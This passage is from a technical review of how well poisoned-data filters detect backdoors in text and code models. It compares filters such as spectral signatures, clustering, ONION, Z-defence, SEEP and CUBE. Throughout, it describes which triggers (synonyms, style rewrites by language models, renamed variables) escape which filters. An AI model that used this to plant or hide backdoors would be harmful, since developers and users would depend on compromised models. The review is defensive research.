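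The filter split the reviews labelled "negative" without error into 4,798 clean reviews and 479 poisoned ones. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 10% of the negative class. Judging by the cluster sizes, this means 10% of the number of clean reviews, or 9% of the class after the poison was added. The silhouette score was 0.30 with the poison and 0.07 without it, a wider gap than in any of the nine image classes in the same comparison. A new model trained without the smaller cluster classified 95% of the reviews in that cluster as positive.

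The trigger was very easy to find because no clean review contains the signature, it is always in the same place, and every poisoned review has the wrong label. This type of convolutional network also keeps only the strongest response from each word-pattern detector, so a single detector for the signature may be enough to separate the poisoned reviews from the clean ones. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues call the text experiment an "initial exploration".

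*RobustNLP* (Omar, 2023) reports detection accuracies of about 66–93% for k-means clustering on three types of text classifier. These figures are hard to use because the paper describes k-means with settings that belong to a different, density-based algorithm, and it is unclear whether the method detects poisoned examples or backdoored models.

### Filters that look for suspicious words

Defenders have an advantage with text that they lack with images, because a program can search for a trigger made of words. Three methods do this, each using a different criterion for which words are suspicious.

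ONION finds disruptive words by their effect on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In "it's a scattershot affair tq, but when it hits its mark it's brilliant", the meaningless "tq" raises the perplexity sharply. ONION recalculates the perplexity without each word in turn, and removes any word whose absence lowers it by more than a threshold. The method was designed for live queries, but the same test can run on training texts.

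Backdoor keyword identification (BKI) measures how much each word changes the classifier's hidden state, the internal vector that the model updates as it processes the text. Words that have a large effect in many examples with the same label are candidate triggers, and the defender removes the training examples that contain them.

Z-defence needs no model at all. It looks for phrases that occur with one label more often than chance would explain, and removes every training example that contains them. Suppose that a dataset has two equally common labels, and that a phrase occurs in $n$ examples, of which a share $\hat p$ are negative. The z-score of the phrase is

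$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}.$$

Consider three invented cases with $n=1{,}000$. If every example containing "tq" is negative, its score is 31.6. If 80% of the reviews containing "dull" are negative, its score is 19.0. If an attacker often uses a synonym that is also common in clean positive and negative reviews, only 60% of the reviews containing it might be negative, for a score of 6.3. The threshold therefore has to separate triggers from ordinary words that carry real sentiment, and a trigger spread over many common words can score lower than those words.

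### Filters that compare representations

CUBE is the most similar method to activation clustering. It trains a model on the suspect data and groups the representations with HDBSCAN, a variant of the density-based algorithm DBSCAN, which can keep a clean class in a single cluster. Within each label, CUBE treats the small clusters as poison.

DAN requires a set of validation examples that the defender knows to be clean. It measures how far each suspect example is from them in the model's representations and treats the most distant ones as poisoned, so the defender doesn't have to guess which cluster is clean.

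He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, propose a filter that finds a few poisoned examples first and then uses them to find the rest. Like Telltale, the filter that records losses on images, SEEP uses the history of training. A backdoored model tends to become extremely confident about poisoned examples. If $p_e(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label of example $i$ after the $e$-th of $E$ passes through the data, SEEP calculates

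$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{1-p_e(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

This score magnifies small differences near certainty. A probability of 0.99 contributes 100 to the sum, and a probability of 0.999 contributes 1,000. The filter then has three steps:

1. Take the 1% of examples with the highest scores as seeds.
2. Add the five nearest neighbours of each suspicious example, measured in the model's last hidden layer, and repeat with the enlarged set.
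3. Stop when the newly added examples lie, on average, in a region where the seeds are very sparse.

The filter depends on both the scores and the search for neighbours. When He and colleagues chose the seeds by the ordinary average probability, the seeds included a few clean examples, and the search added their neighbours. Against a trigger made of synonyms, the filter then discarded 88% of the clean examples in one dataset, compared with 0.5% for the original score. When they discarded the same number of examples by score alone, the synonym attack on film reviews still succeeded 95.6% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the full method.

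### Four filters against the same attacks

He and colleagues compared SEEP with activation clustering, DAN and Z-defence on four datasets: film reviews (SST-2), possibly offensive tweets (OLID), news stories sorted by topic (AG News), and questions each paired with a sentence (QNLI). They poisoned 20% of each dataset, giving the poisoned examples wrong labels, and fine-tuned BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, on the data. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 94–100% of the time.

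The table averages the paper's separate results for the four datasets. For each filter, the first number is recall and the second is attack success after filtering. The second column shows how often a model trained on clean data gave the attacker's target.

| Trigger | Clean model | Activation clustering | DAN | Z-defence | SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare words | 11% | 29%, 100% | 94%, 41% | 100%, 12% | 100%, 11% |
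| Inserted sentence | 10% | 29%, 100% | 96%, 51% | 100%, 11% | 100%, 11% |
| Sentence structure | 19% | 54%, 98% | 73%, 63% | 97%, 54% | 99%, 23% |
| Synonyms | 22% | 24%, 96% | 76%, 76% | 53%, 97% | 96%, 36% |

Z-defence, which counts phrases, found nearly all the training examples poisoned with inserted words or sentences, and the retrained models behaved about as well as models trained on clean data. It failed when the attack used synonyms instead, missing 82% of the poisoned film reviews and 24% of the poisoned question pairs. The backdoor still worked almost as well as before in all four datasets.

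Z-defence found 97% of the examples whose trigger was a sentence structure. This is more surprising because such examples need not share any words, though in practice they seem to. The structure begins with a subordinate clause, and all three examples that He and colleagues print begin with "if" or "when". A word that opens thousands of poisoned sentences will correlate with the target label even if the attacker intended only the grammar as a trigger.

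DAN's results depended heavily on the dataset. It removed at least 98% of the poisoned news stories for every trigger, but only 4% of the poisoned film reviews with the unusual structure. SEEP was the only filter with a recall above 90% in every test. DAN and activation clustering normally have to be given the number of examples to discard. He and colleagues gave them the number that SEEP discarded, which was fairly generous to them. They tuned SEEP's settings on the rare-word attack on film reviews and didn't retune them for the other triggers.

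Some filters with high recall barely weakened the attack, which the averages don't show. DAN removed 98% of the 21,600 news stories poisoned with synonyms, missing about 415, and the attack still succeeded 94.9% of the time. SEEP missed about 134, and the success rate fell to 20.1%, still well above the clean model's 1.3%. Yet when SEEP missed nearly 1,300 film reviews poisoned with synonyms, the attack succeeded only seven percentage points more often than on a clean model. He and colleagues don't explain this difference. The missed reviews may have contained weak versions of the trigger, as did many of the poisoned images that filters missed.

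The filters also discarded a lot of clean text, with little effect on accuracy. Against the inserted-sentence attack, SEEP discarded 23% of the clean news stories and Z-defence 25% of the clean film reviews. In both cases, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within one percentage point of the unfiltered model's. These datasets are large for the task, and accuracy might fall more with a smaller one.

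### Why clustering failed

Activation clustering did far worse on the news stories than on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. It discarded 29–36% of the clean stories and less than 0.3% of the poisoned ones. Discarding the same number at random would have removed around a quarter of the poisoned ones, so the filter must have separated clean from poisoned stories quite well and then discarded the wrong group.

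One possible explanation is the amount of poison. The attacker's target was "Sports", one of four equally large classes. If 20% of the whole dataset is poison and all of it is labeled "Sports", it makes up 44–50% of that class, depending on how the attacker adds it. A filter that treats the smaller cluster as poison can then easily pick the wrong one, particularly if a few clean stories end up in the poisoned cluster. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter also missed over 99.9% of the tweets with inserted words or sentences, even though that dataset has only two classes and the poison was probably a clear minority of the target class.

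Clean text can also form its own groups. He et al. plotted BERT's representations of the film reviews and found two separate groups of outliers. They argue that this makes it very hard to identify the poisoned reviews from the representations alone.

SEEP used the last hidden layer of the same kind of model, and its neighbour search found 90–100% of the poisoned texts, so most of them must lie close to each other and away from most clean texts. The poor results of clustering therefore aren't evidence against latent separability in text. A filter is more likely to be able to use this separation if it starts with a few reliable examples of poison than if it has to interpret unlabelled groups.

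The choice of where to stop still matters. When He and colleagues replaced SEEP's density estimate with a mixture of Gaussians, the synonym attack on film reviews succeeded 51.0% of the time after filtering, up from 29.4%. With the original estimate, the result held up reasonably well on larger classifiers. The same attack on the same dataset succeeded 17–34% of the time across six models with up to seven billion parameters.

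### When the labels are correct

All the attacks in that comparison used wrong labels. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) studied clean-label attacks and introduced one whose trigger is a single feature of style, such as old-fashioned wording or a conversational tone. A large language model rewrites ordinary texts to have this feature. The attacker can then keep the rewrites that a clean model is most likely to misclassify. This selection serves the same purpose as the perturbations that made clean-label images harder to recognise.

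The main tests added poison equal to 5% of the clean dataset, or about 350 film reviews and 5,400 news stories. If the classes were equally large, the poison made up about 9% of the enlarged target class for the reviews and 17% for the news stories. A third dataset contained blog posts to be sorted by the author's age group. The victim model was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

Across five attacks and three datasets, neither ONION nor BKI lowered the attack success rate by more than about five percentage points. One of the attacks inserts the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", which people notice easily. Each word of that sentence fits the words around it, so deleting one word at a time may not reveal the inserted sentence.

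Poisoned text is harder for ONION to detect when a language model has rewritten it. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to work a chosen trigger word into film reviews. One result was "Beautifully lame, even among the ranks of lame horror flicks." In their test with wrong labels, the original reviews had an average perplexity of 296. Inserting a rare word raised the average to 847, while ChatGPT's rewrites lowered it to 95. ChatGPT's versions were thus more predictable than the originals, so a filter that looks for disruptive words has little to find.

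CUBE did better. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate before and after CUBE, as You and Lowd report it.

| Trigger | Film reviews | News stories | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 95.7%, 95.2% | 99.2%, 37.0% | 100%, 70.2% |
| Sentence structure | 80.6%, 22.0% | 99.3%, 29.6% | 99.8%, 60.6% |
| Biblical style, from a style-transfer model | 66.5%, 21.5% | 86.1%, 18.1% | 90.1%, 58.8% |
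| Biblical style, from a large language model | 99.6%, 6.0% | 100%, 11.1% | 100%, 69.0% |
| One feature of biblical style | 99.7%, 43.5% | 99.4%, 10.3% | 99.5%, 51.1% |

(Another table in the paper gives 45.3% instead of 43.5% for the last trigger on film reviews.)

You and Lowd don't report how often a clean model predicts the target label on these triggered texts. For film reviews, a rough estimate comes from one of their attacks, which paraphrased the reviews with no particular style specified and succeeded 10.9% of the time. The 6.0% after CUBE therefore probably means that the backdoor was gone. The blog results are much harder to interpret, because even a clean model was only 55% accurate on those posts and may often assign a triggered post to the target age group by mistake.

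CUBE tended to work either well or not at all. In You and Lowd's tests of twelve style features on the news stories, CUBE lowered the attack's success rate to between 9% and 22% for eight of them. For three others, including a common type of political wording, it didn't lower the rate at all. They don't report recall, so we can't tell whether CUBE failed to separate the poisoned stories in those three cases or separated them and kept the wrong cluster.

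People and filters were good at detecting different attacks. Seven students looked for outliers in a mix of clean and poisoned film reviews. They missed only 22% of the reviews with the inserted sentence, the only trigger in the table that CUBE failed to weaken on film reviews. They missed 36% of the reviews that a language model had rewritten in full biblical style, which CUBE handled well, and 45% of those with just one feature of that style. There were only 20 poisoned reviews per attack, but the results suggest that a manual check and a representation filter could complement each other.

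The students' judgements also suggest that not all of these attacks are "clean-label". In a separate task, they read reviews without seeing the labels and judged whether each was positive or negative. Their majority verdict matched the intended label for 93% of the clean reviews, compared with 69% of those with an inserted sentence and 18% of those with an altered structure. The paraphrasing used to alter the structure had apparently lost or reversed the meaning. CUBE's success against this attack on film reviews is therefore weak evidence about how well it detects correctly labelled poison. Results for the attacks that used large language models are better evidence, because their labels nearly always matched the students' verdicts.

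Li and colleagues found CUBE much less effective. They poisoned a dataset of film reviews with either about 20 wrongly labelled reviews (0.3% of the dataset) or about 200 correctly labelled ones (3%). Across twelve tests, CUBE lowered the attacks' success rate by only 2–7 percentage points. One of the attacks with correct labels used a language model to imitate a chosen style, and it succeeded 89.3% of the time despite CUBE. You and Lowd tested the same method with about 350 poisoned reviews in biblical style, and CUBE stopped it. The larger number of poisoned reviews may explain the different result, but the victim models, the training and possibly the styles also differed.

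### What a fair test of the spectral filter would need

None of these comparisons includes the original spectral filter. He and colleagues discuss it as one of the main approaches but don't test it, and neither You and Lowd nor Li and colleagues use it as a baseline. The results for activation clustering can't be used to judge the spectral filter, because the two methods can fail in different ways. Applying the spectral filter to a model like BERT also requires choices that barely arise with an image classifier, and a poor choice could make the filter look worse than it is.

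The filters need a single vector for each text, but BERT computes one for every token at every layer. Averaging these vectors could hide a one-word trigger in a long review, especially in early layers, where the trigger has had little effect on the vectors of neighbouring words. It seems safer to use the vector from which the classifier predicts the label, since any backdoor has to change the prediction through that vector.

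Pretraining may also weaken the spectral filter, which relies on training to amplify the trigger. BERT has already learned a great deal about topic, tone and grammar before it sees any poison, and He and colleagues fine-tuned it for only three passes through the data. Much of the variation in its representations may come from pretraining, so the direction of greatest variance may not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

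This is a reason to try several singular vectors. If a class contains two groups of outliers, as the film reviews did, the first singular vector may point to the clean group and the second to the poison. A fair comparison would report results for a range of layers and numbers of singular vectors, chosen without knowing which texts are poisoned.

The usual poisoning rate on text is another obstacle. Poisoning 20% of the whole news dataset means 21,600 poisoned stories, so a filter with a budget of 1.5 times that number would remove 32,400 stories per class. If the attacker relabels stories drawn evenly from the other three classes, each of those classes has only 19,800 stories left, and the filter would delete them all. Revealing the target class would solve that problem, but poisoned and clean stories would still be hard to tell apart by their scores. Poison makes up 44% of the target class,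 so the poisoned group's average is only 1.25 times as far from the class average as the clean group's. The squared scores of typical poisoned and clean examples would then differ by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 361 if 5% of the class were poisoned.

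## Do the filters work on models of source code?

Researchers have tested the spectral filter far more on code than on text. In some tests it removed all the poisoned examples, and in others it did no better than chance. Part of the difference comes from choices that researchers hardly have to make with an image classifier, such as which internal vector to examine and how many singular vectors to use.

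### One ranking for the whole dataset

Tran and colleagues' filter compares each image only with others that have the same label. A model that predicts method names has no short list of labels, because its output is a sequence of words. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore computed one mean and one set of singular vectors for the whole dataset and ranked all the methods in the training data together. When 5% of the data was poisoned, they discarded the 7.5% with the highest scores, so a filter that picked methods at random would have had a recall of about 7.5%.

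When all the code examples are ranked together, poison makes up almost the same share as it did in Tran and colleagues' image tests, where the 250 poisoned images were 4.8% of the target class after they were added. But the clean examples vary more when they include every kind of method, so the directions of greatest variance may reflect ordinary differences, such as a method's length or purpose.

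A defender could probably also detect attacks with a static target by counting repeated outputs, without using representations. At 5% poison, about 25,800 Java methods had the name "create entry". In Yang and colleagues' attack on models that describe code, 15,000 of the 300,000 training functions had the same eleven-word description. These tests are good evidence about how the filter behaves, but a careful attacker would vary the outputs.

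### Encoder output or context vectors?

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested two models that predict a method's name from its code. Their sequence-to-sequence model takes the method as a list of tokens. The other, code2seq, uses the method's syntax tree, which records how the parts of the program fit together, and turns a sample of paths through the tree into vectors. In both models, an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the name one word at a time.

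For each word, the decoder uses attention, which means it takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, with more weight on those that matter for that word. This average is the word's context vector.

The filter could therefore use either the encoder output or the context vectors. The encoder output is a single vector for each method. In the sequence model it is the encoder's final state, and in code2seq it is the plain average of all the path vectors. A method has one context vector for every predicted word, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi scored each method by its highest-scoring context vector.

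The table shows recall when 5% of the dataset was poisoned. In each cell, the first number is for the encoder output and the second is for the context vectors.

| Target | Trigger | Sequence model, Java | Sequence model, Python | code2seq, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Fixed | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 17.6%, 96.9% |
| Static | Grammatical | 99.9%, 100% | 100%, 99.9% | 6.0%, 96.0% |
| Dynamic | Fixed | 48.2%, 99.8% | 99.9%, 92.4% | 12.9%, 96.7% |
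| Dynamic | Grammatical | 98.6%, 6.7% | 99.8%, 97.4% | 4.1%, 93.0% |

Filtering with code2seq's encoder output was nearly useless. In the first row, the attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time after filtering, no less than before. Filtering the same data with the context vectors reduced the success rate to 2.2%.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi explain that the encoder output is an average over all paths, while the model relies heavily on attention for its predictions. A line of dead code adds a few paths to a method that already has many, so the average changes only slightly. But the decoder can give those paths a large weight when it predicts "create entry", and the trigger then dominates the context vector.

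Neither representation was always better. On the sequence model with Java and a dynamic target, the context vectors were much better for the fixed trigger, while the encoder output was much better for the grammatical one. A defender wouldn't know which trigger to expect. But in all twelve cases, at least one representation had a recall of 93% or more, so discarding everything that either one flagged would have reached this level each time. It would also have removed up to 15% of the dataset.

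In a test on 10,000 programs, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried two simpler representations: counts of the tokens in each program, and the vectors that the model stores for individual tokens. Neither separated the poisoned programs from the clean ones, even though every poisoned program contained the same statement. Raw pixels had also failed to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

In Python with a dynamic target, the attack succeeded only about 18% of the time before filtering, yet the filter caught at least 92% of the poison with either representation. This is unexpected because filters in the image experiments tended to miss poison that the model had only partly learned. The model had probably learned to recognise the trigger but often failed to produce the exact name that counted as a success.

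### Using more than one singular vector

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also found that the top singular vector alone was often not enough, so they used the top $k$. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix $V$, the score is the length of the example's projection onto them:

$$s(x_i)=\lVert (R(x_i)-\bar R)\,V^\top\rVert_2.$$

With $k=1$, this gives the same ranking as the original filter. The results in the table use $k=10$. In several cases with context vectors, recall was low at $k=1$ and rose sharply with a larger $k$, although increasing $k$ didn't always help.

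They suggest that a trigger in code, unlike a single pixel, is a complex structural change that shows up in many directions. This is plausible for the grammatical trigger but less so for the fixed one, which is always the same statement. Another possible explanation is the lack of classes. If the first few directions of greatest variance reflect ordinary differences between methods, the poison may lie mostly along a later one, as in the two-dimensional example with 1% poison.

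### Renamed variables in pretrained models

The 2020 tests used fairly small models trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues ran the spectral filter on CodeBERT, a model pretrained on a large body of code, after fine-tuning it on the poisoned data. They used the encoder output and compared one, two and three singular vectors. The table shows recall with 5% of the dataset poisoned and the usual budget, so chance recall is again 7.5%.

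| Task | Trigger | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing code | Fixed | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Describing code | Grammatical | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Describing code | Renamed variables | 15.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Predicting names | Fixed | 86.5% | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| Predicting names | Grammatical | 42.5% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Predicting names | Renamed variables | 41.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |

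The filter removed nearly all the dead-code poison from data for a pretrained model, so pretraining doesn't by itself hide a backdoor. Using a second singular vector made a large difference for grammatical triggers in name prediction, which is consistent with the earlier study.

The filter did much worse when the trigger was a set of renamed variables. In the description task, recall fell below chance when the filter used more vectors. Yang and colleagues give three reasons why these poisoned examples are hard to separate from clean ones. First, changing a few names alters a program less than inserting a statement does. Second, the new names push the program towards the target output, so it needn't lie far from clean programs with similar outputs. Third, the names differ between programs, so the poisoned examples don't cluster together.

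However, the backdoored model gives the same output for nearly all triggered programs, so it must represent them similarly at some point before producing that output. Yang and colleagues examined only the encoder. They might have found a clearer sign of the backdoor in the context vectors, which made the filter work on code2seq.

After filtering, the attack with renamed variables still succeeded 93% of the time on average in the description task and 77% in name prediction. Both kinds of dead code fell from 100% to between 8% and 14%. These figures slightly favour the defender, because Yang and colleagues also ran the filter on the test inputs and counted an attack as successful only if the filter missed the input. (In a later retest, Le and colleagues found the reverse, with renamed variables surviving the filter least often.)

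### The clusters contained more information than they seemed to

Yang and colleagues concluded that activation clustering doesn't separate poisoned code from clean code for any of the three triggers. They split the whole dataset into two groups and expected the smaller one to contain about 5% of the examples. Instead it contained between 36% and 48%, and at most 12% of those were poisoned.

That conclusion is a little too strong. In the description task with the grammatical trigger, the smaller cluster held 42% of all examples, of which 12.25% were poison. That poison made up about 5% of the dataset, which is practically all of the poison. With the fixed trigger, all the poison was in the larger cluster. Even with renamed variables, about 91% of the poison was in a cluster that held 48% of the data.

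In this task, clustering put almost all the poison in one cluster for every trigger, but it put about half of the clean code there too. The difference between the two groups was real but too small to use for filtering. The results for name prediction were less clear. The smaller cluster contained 87% of the poison with the fixed trigger, but only 41% with the grammatical trigger and 33% with renamed variables.

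The set-up also differed from the original method. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues clustered each class separately, using ten numbers per example from independent component analysis. Yang and colleagues joined the vectors for all 256 token positions into one long vector and kept only the three directions of greatest variance. Because there were no classes to separate first, a split into two groups would naturally follow the largest ordinary division in the code. Splitting the data into more groups, or splitting each cluster again, might have isolated the poison.

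### Code search

The filters work much less well on models that search for code. These models have two encoders, one for the query and one for the code, and rank snippets by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Training moves each query's vector closer to the matching snippet's vector and further from those of other snippets.

*You See What I Want You to See* (Wan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on queries that contain a common word, such as "file". The attacker inserts a harmless logging statement into the code of training pairs whose query contains this word, so the model learns to associate the statement with the word. The main test used a fixed trigger and poisoned every training pair for "file", about 6% of the dataset. The attacker then tried to promote snippets that initially ranked about halfway down the list of results. The share that reached the top five was 73%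 on a recurrent network, 5% on a small Transformer trained from scratch, and zero on CodeBERT, although the average position on CodeBERT improved from 44% of the way down the list to 29%.

Wan and colleagues then ran the spectral filter with one singular vector. For the fixed trigger on the recurrent network, its recall was 26.7% and its false positive rate was 4.6%, so it did better than discarding examples at random. In the other five tests, recall was between 3.1% and 9.8%. In three of the six tests, the filter discarded a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones.

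*BadCS* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a stronger attack that gave similar results. This is a different Qi team from the one that attacked image filters. The attacker first pairs each query with an unrelated snippet, then adds a keyword to the query and a trigger to the code. Since the query and the code have nothing else in common, the model can fit the pair only by linking the keyword to the trigger. The attacker also controls the training, and trains the new model to copy an unpoisoned model's rankings for ordinary queries but to rank triggered code first when the query contains the keyword. Between 81% and 100% of the promoted snippets reached the top five, including on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also uses the flow of data through a program.

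Across 24 combinations of model, language and trigger, the filter's recall ranged from 5.5% to 28.9%. The average was 15.3%, barely above the 13.6% expected from flagging the same number of examples at random. The highest recall, on GraphCodeBERT with a fixed trigger, came with a false positive rate of 12.1%.

The reported percentages are consistent with a test on 149 poisoned and about 1,490 clean Python examples, and a smaller set in Java. If so, the filter at its best found 43 poisoned examples, where chance would find about 20. The difference is too large to be luck, but the filter still found far too few to be useful. It had also done about as well as chance against BadCode, so all three of these code search studies agree.

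### What explains the drop?

The table compares recall for fixed dead-code triggers, which all these studies tested. For the 2020 tests, it gives the result for the better representation.

| Study | Task | Models | Poisoned share of dataset | Singular vectors | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, static target | Predicting names | Sequence model, code2seq | 5% | 10 | 97–100% |
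| Yang and colleagues | Predicting names | CodeBERT | 5% | 1–3 | 87–98% |
| Yang and colleagues | Describing code | CodeBERT | 5% | 1–3 | 99% |
| Wan and colleagues | Searching code | Recurrent network, Transformer, CodeBERT | up to 6% | 1 | 6–27% |
| Qi and colleagues (BadCS) | Searching code | The same three and GraphCodeBERT | about 9% | not stated | 7–29% |

The choice of model doesn't explain much. CodeBERT appears in both the best and the worst results, and the filter also failed on a recurrent network. The trigger doesn't explain much either, since dead code was easy to find in one task and hard to find in another. The trigger does clearly matter for renamed variables, since Yang and colleagues tested all three types of trigger on the same tasks. The search experiments used a similar or larger amount of poison.

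The number of singular vectors may explain part of the gap. Wan and colleagues used only one, and in Yang and colleagues' name-prediction task, filtering with one vector missed more than half of the grammatical triggers. But one vector was enough to find at least 86% of the fixed triggers in both of Yang and colleagues' tasks, so the number of vectors is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

That leaves the task as the most likely explanation. When every triggered program has the same output, training strongly favours giving them all similar representations. Wan and colleagues' attack resembles a clean-label attack, because the code in each poisoned pair still matches its query. The encoder therefore has to keep the program's meaning and move its vector only slightly towards "file".

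That explanation doesn't cover BadCS, whose pairs don't match. But the BadCS attacker trains the model to imitate a clean one, which may keep its representations close to the clean model's. The filter can also work when the outputs differ, as the results with dynamic targets show, although those outputs all changed in the same way, by gaining the word "new".

A weak backdoor may also explain some of the failures. In Wan and colleagues' main test, CodeBERT learned the backdoor only weakly, so the filter may have had little to detect. But the recurrent network learned it well, and the filter still found only 3.1% of the grammatical triggers.

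A spectral filter might still work for code search. Wan and colleagues chose one representation for each model, and on code2seq recall was 18% or 97% depending on a similar choice. To find out whether the task explains the poor results, someone would have to poison a search model and a description model built on the same encoder, then run the filter on both with a range of layers and values of $k$.

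### Looking for unnatural code

Other filters examine the code itself. ONION, which looks for words that disrupt a text, can do this if it scores them with a language model trained on code. Yang and colleagues used CodeGPT, which has the GPT-2 architecture, and gave ONION the number of tokens in each trigger. In the description task, 42% of the tokens that ONION ranked as most suspicious belonged to the trigger when the trigger was fixed, 21% when it was grammatical and 13% when it was a set of renamed variables.

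In name prediction, the figures for the last two triggers match to two decimal places, while the figure for the fixed trigger falls to 16%. The trigger and the language model were the same, so the table may contain an error.

ONION can disable a trigger without finding all of it. When Yang and colleagues deleted the most suspicious token from each test input, the fixed-trigger backdoor almost never worked. In the description task, deleting one token blocked only 3% of the attacks with the grammatical trigger, but deleting five blocked more than 95%. Deleting up to five tokens made little difference to the attack with renamed variables. Deleting tokens is riskier in a program than in a film review, though, because it can leave code that the model can't process correctly.

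Backdoor keyword identification also examines one token at a time. In Qi and colleagues' BadCS tests, it caught 71–100% of the poisoned examples when the trigger was a new function name. When the trigger was a whole statement, it caught none on either pretrained model, perhaps because removing one token leaves enough of the statement to activate the backdoor. The percentages suggest that these tests used only 14 poisoned examples in Python and 10 in Java, so only the largest differences are informative.

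KillBadCode, the method in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), looks for unnatural tokens across many programs at once. It trains a small language model on a few clean snippets, which need no labels, then measures how much each token affects the naturalness of a whole set of suspect snippets. A trigger that recurs in thousands of programs has a much larger effect on the set than a strange name that an ordinary programmer chose for one project, so pooling the programs should reduce false alarms.

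Unlike spectral signatures and activation clustering, the filter also doesn't require training a backdoored model first. The paper reports that the filter clearly outperformed four other methods across 20 detection scenarios. In principle, pooling should help least when the trigger varies between programs, as AFRAIDOOR's renamed variables do.

### Removing one line at a time

*Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) presents OSeqL, a method for testing individual inputs to a trained model. OSeqL removes each line of a program in turn and records how the prediction changes. Suppose a backdoored model calls a vulnerable function "safe" because it contains the unused variable `int capacity = 5333;`. Removing that line changes the prediction to "vulnerable", while removing almost any other line leaves it unchanged.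 OSeqL flags a line for a person to inspect if removing it reverses the prediction and changes the model's confidence by an unusually large amount.

The method found over 90% of the triggered inputs in nearly all tests across five models and two tasks. It also picked out the correct line 98% of the time on average. The tests made this easier because Hussain and colleagues included only triggered inputs that had fooled the model. If inserting a line reverses a prediction, removing it will usually restore the original prediction.

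The problem is that OSeqL raises many false alarms. It flagged 55% of the clean inputs when the task was to find vulnerabilities in C code, and 75% when it was to decide whether two Java programs do the same thing. Its average F1 scores were 0.78 and 0.72, but flagging every input would have scored 0.67, because half of the test inputs contained a trigger.

In the vulnerability task, 39% of the false alarms came from lines containing a single curly brace, probably because removing a brace breaks the syntax. Ignoring these lines raised the F1 score from 0.74 to 0.82. With CodeBERT and one of the outlier tests, ignoring them cut the false positive rate from 59% to 27%. At that rate, a reviewer would still have to check about 270 clean programs for each one with a trigger if one query in a thousand carried a trigger.

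The method could also run on training data. At 3.5 seconds per function, testing 300,000 functions would take about 12 days on one machine, followed by a very long manual review. The method would probably fail against triggers that rename variables, because a renamed variable appears on many lines and removing one line leaves most of the trigger in place. Hussain and colleagues tested it only on triggers that were single lines of dead code.

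### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has a backdoored model but no training data can try to work out the trigger. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called EliBadCode. For each possible label, it searches for a short sequence of tokens that makes the model give that label to clean programs. If such a sequence is much easier to find for one label than for the others, that label is probably the attacker's target.

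The search space is enormous. CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible sequences of five. EliBadCode reduces the number in four steps and then repairs the model:

1. Remove tokens that couldn't be part of a variable or function name in the programming language.
2. Find names in each program that have little influence on the model's prediction, and put the candidate trigger there.
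3. Use the gradient of the loss to choose promising replacements for the candidate's tokens, and keep those that work best.
4. Strip out tokens that don't contribute to the effect.
5. Insert the result into clean programs and fine-tune the model so that it no longer responds with the target.

The second step is there because almost any model has weak points. At a position where the model is very sensitive, the search may find a change that fools it even if it has no backdoor.

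In vulnerability detection, EliBadCode lowered the success rate of the BadCode attack from 99.76% to 2.64% on average, while accuracy on clean programs fell by 0.01%. Sun and colleagues tested 27 combinations of attack, task and model, including attacks that used AFRAIDOOR's renamed variables.

This method repairs the model rather than filtering its training data, so the result isn't comparable with recall. It doesn't identify the poisoned examples, so a developer who trains on the same data again will reintroduce the backdoor. It also requires a manageable list of possible targets, such as "safe" and "vulnerable". The target for a model that writes descriptions could be any sentence, which is the same problem Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi faced when they had no classes to search.

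### Why static analysis isn't enough

Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, is another possible defence. Hussain and colleagues consider dead code and logging statements easy to detect this way, and Sun and colleagues say the same of statement triggers in general. This is true of the simplest triggers. A compiler can warn about an unused variable, and a basic rule can find Wan and colleagues' fixed trigger, a loop that runs zero times. But clean programs also contain unused variables and leftover logging, so a warning is weak evidence of poisoning. The conditions in grammatical triggers, such as a test of whether a sine is below −2, are harder for these tools to resolve.

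These tools can't detect a trigger that consists of renamed variables. A scanner for security flaws won't help either, because the poisoned training examples needn't have any. In Wan and colleagues' attack, the attacker can train the model on working code that contains the trigger but no vulnerability. The vulnerability, such as a file that the program never closes, has to appear only in the snippet that the attacker later promotes. In attacks on models that describe code, a poisoned example can pair a harmless program with a false description, and a tool that analyses only the program can't detect the false description.

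## Does detection improve when more of the data is poisoned?

Filters usually find a larger share of the poison when there is more of it. The defender isn't necessarily better off, because the small share that a filter misses in a large attack can be enough to keep the backdoor working. Results also differ between studies, partly because the studies let filters discard different numbers of examples.

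### Twice as many poisoned images

Tran and colleagues repeated each of their 18 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images instead of 250. The spectral filter missed 19 of the 9,000 poisoned images, down from 116 of 4,500. In the attack with the most missed images, the number fell from 57 to 7. In two others it fell from 24 to 0 and from 10 to 3. It rose in only one attack, from 1 to 4.

Almost all of this improvement came from backdoors that the model hadn't learned well from 250 images.

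| Attacks, by success before filtering with 250 images | Missed with 250 images each | Missed with 500 images each |
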